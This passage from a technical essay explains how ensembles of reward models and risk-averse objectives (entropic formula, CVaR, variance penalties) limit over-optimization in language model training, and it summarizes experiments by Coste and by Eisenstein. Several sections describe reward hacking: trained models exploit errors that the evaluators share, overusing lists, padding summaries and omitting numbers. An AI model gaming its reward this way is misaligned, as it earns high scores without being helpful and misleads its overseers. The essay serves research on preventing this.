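The right-hand side is the entropic formula from the table. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score R by exp(−R/θ) and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

At θ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a score of −3 from 0.2 to about 0.974. The mean score falls to about −2.87 and the KL divergence is about 1.45, so the suspect answer is worth −2.87 + 1.45 = −1.42. The adversary behind CVaR has a fixed limit on how far it can shift the probabilities, while this one incurs a larger penalty the further it shifts them.

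The formula approaches the mean score as θ grows, because any change is penalized too heavily, and the minimum score as θ approaches zero, because the penalty disappears. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ, which is a variance penalty with k = 1/(2θ).

The ten scores are far from normal, so the exact formula and the variance penalty can differ a lot for the suspect answer.

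| θ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At θ = 1, the variance penalty is too mild because it ignores how lopsided the scores are. When θ is below 0.5, it puts the suspect answer's score under −3, lower than any of the ten models does. Hahami and colleagues point out that no set of probabilities over those models could justify such a score. With the exact formula, the suspect answer beats the safe one again once θ is above about 10.9.

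The derivation fixes k only after one chooses θ. Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the language model, mainly for simplicity, and they note that the two have different roles. The KL weight limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, and θ sets how much to distrust the reward model.

They also derive an optimistic version. It treats exp(R/θ), after a shift in the scores, as the probability that an answer is the best possible and averages this over the uncertainty, which gives

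$$\theta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(R/\theta)\big].$$

At θ = 1, the suspect answer is then worth 1.78, more than its mean of 1.0. Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward can therefore make a suspect answer more attractive.

Every version is less reliable with a small ensemble. If a fifth of all plausible reward models would give an answer a low score, the chance that none of five independent models would is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a typical error of about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiments, still recommend the variance penalty as the default because the finer details of a distribution are even harder to estimate from so few models.

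The entropic formula treats every kind of spread the same way. For ranking individual answers, Dorka's risk-averse objective is the same formula with θ = 1/λ, applied to spread between ratings. If the ten scores came from ten people, the calculation and the choice would be the same, but the agent would be avoiding an answer that two people dislike rather than one that may be worse than it looks.

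### Experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Over-optimization means the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. To measure it without the expense of human raters, they used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, each from a different random seed. In many of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

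The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance led to no over-optimization, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

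In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers clearly worse. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5 times when training maximized their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. This suggests that maximizing the mean moved the language model toward answers on which the reward models disagreed, and that the variance penalty prevented this.

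Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: answering as a helpful assistant, summarizing Reddit posts, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used data from human raters. The researchers also examined where the differences between reward models come from. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They pretrained five such models at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models per task. From the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they built ensembles of five that came from the same pretrained model and ensembles of five that came from different ones.

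The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new answers. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different answers highest among the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

On the Reddit task, the researchers used reward models to choose the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those from the original language model. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model of the largest size, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, over-optimization was also least common with separate pretraining. Because the larger reward model had learned from the same human data as the others, the researchers also used a separate language model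 as a judge. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles helped but showed more reward hacking.

The 90% figure came from the plain mean. Differences between the rules were small, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. So much of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out individual errors rather than from aversion to uncertainty. Coste and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that caution itself helps, at least when labels are noisy. Both studies used reward models far smaller than the leading language models of 2026, so their numbers may not apply at that scale.

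### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the trained language models wrote. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, but after training with an ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid factual errors.

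In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to the same habit. The raters had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. The raters had shown no such preference for lists, so the reward models must all have made the same mistake when extrapolating from the data.

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 0.8 and an independent part with variance 0.2. Averaging five models shrinks only the independent part, so the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. The expected sample variance between the models is 0.2, which comes only from the independent part. A penalty on disagreement therefore misses most of the error, and adding models would not change this. If all ten models gave the suspect answer a score of 2, every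 rule in the table would select it.

These figures are averages over typical answers, and training makes the problem worse by searching for unusual ones. A language model that avoids answers on which the evaluators disagree can still raise its score wherever their shared error is large and positive. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes ensembles through this shared variation but does not claim that it fully describes what an optimizer will do.

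Ensembles of reward models often underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain. The reward models disagree on close comparisons like those in their training data, but training can shift a language model toward answers on which they all extrapolate the same way. Unlike an agent using inverse reward design, an ensemble registers uncertainty about something new only if its members happen to score it differently.

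Asking people more questions can correct errors that the models in an ensemble share, but the models' disagreement may be a poor guide to which questions to ask. If disagreement were a good measure of ignorance, training on comparisons of answers on which the models disagree should improve them more than training on random comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022) tried this with reward models for language and, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports, did no better than random selection. They attributed this to the models' shared pretraining.

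### Newer methods and a missing comparison

Newer work seeks estimates of a reward model's uncertainty that are better or take less compute. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) replaces the ensemble with one network that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. It estimates uncertainty by comparing this distribution with those of other recent answers, then subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Each trained model in its ensemble implies a reward function, and the final model optimizes the lowest of those rewards.

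Another option is to apply Bayesian inference to only the last layer of the reward model. Hahami and colleagues favor this because it gives a normal distribution of scores with little extra computation. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the method captures uncertainty only about how much weight to give the features the network already computes. If none of those features distinguishes a false answer from a true one, the true reward is not among the method's candidate rewards.

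*RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates several such models on accuracy and on calibration, which is how well their uncertainty estimates match how often they are wrong. Good calibration on ordinary comparisons is useful, but it may not hold on new answers, where the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues diverged after looking alike on familiar data. A convincing test therefore has to include the answers a language model finds after a lot of optimization.

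A short search found no experiment that directly compares aversion to outcome risk with aversion to reward uncertainty in language model training. None of the two CVaR studies and two ensemble studies tests both an ensemble and CVaR over sampled answers. Results from the two groups can't be compared either, because the CVaR studies mostly report scores from reward models, while the ensemble studies use separate judges.

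The setup of Coste and colleagues would suit such a comparison because its gold model supplies the true reward. One language model could maximize the CVaR of its sampled answers under a single reward model, while another maximized the mean score under a cautious ensemble rule. A third could do both. To include shared errors, researchers could make the gold model penalize something that the labels don't reflect, such as long answers.
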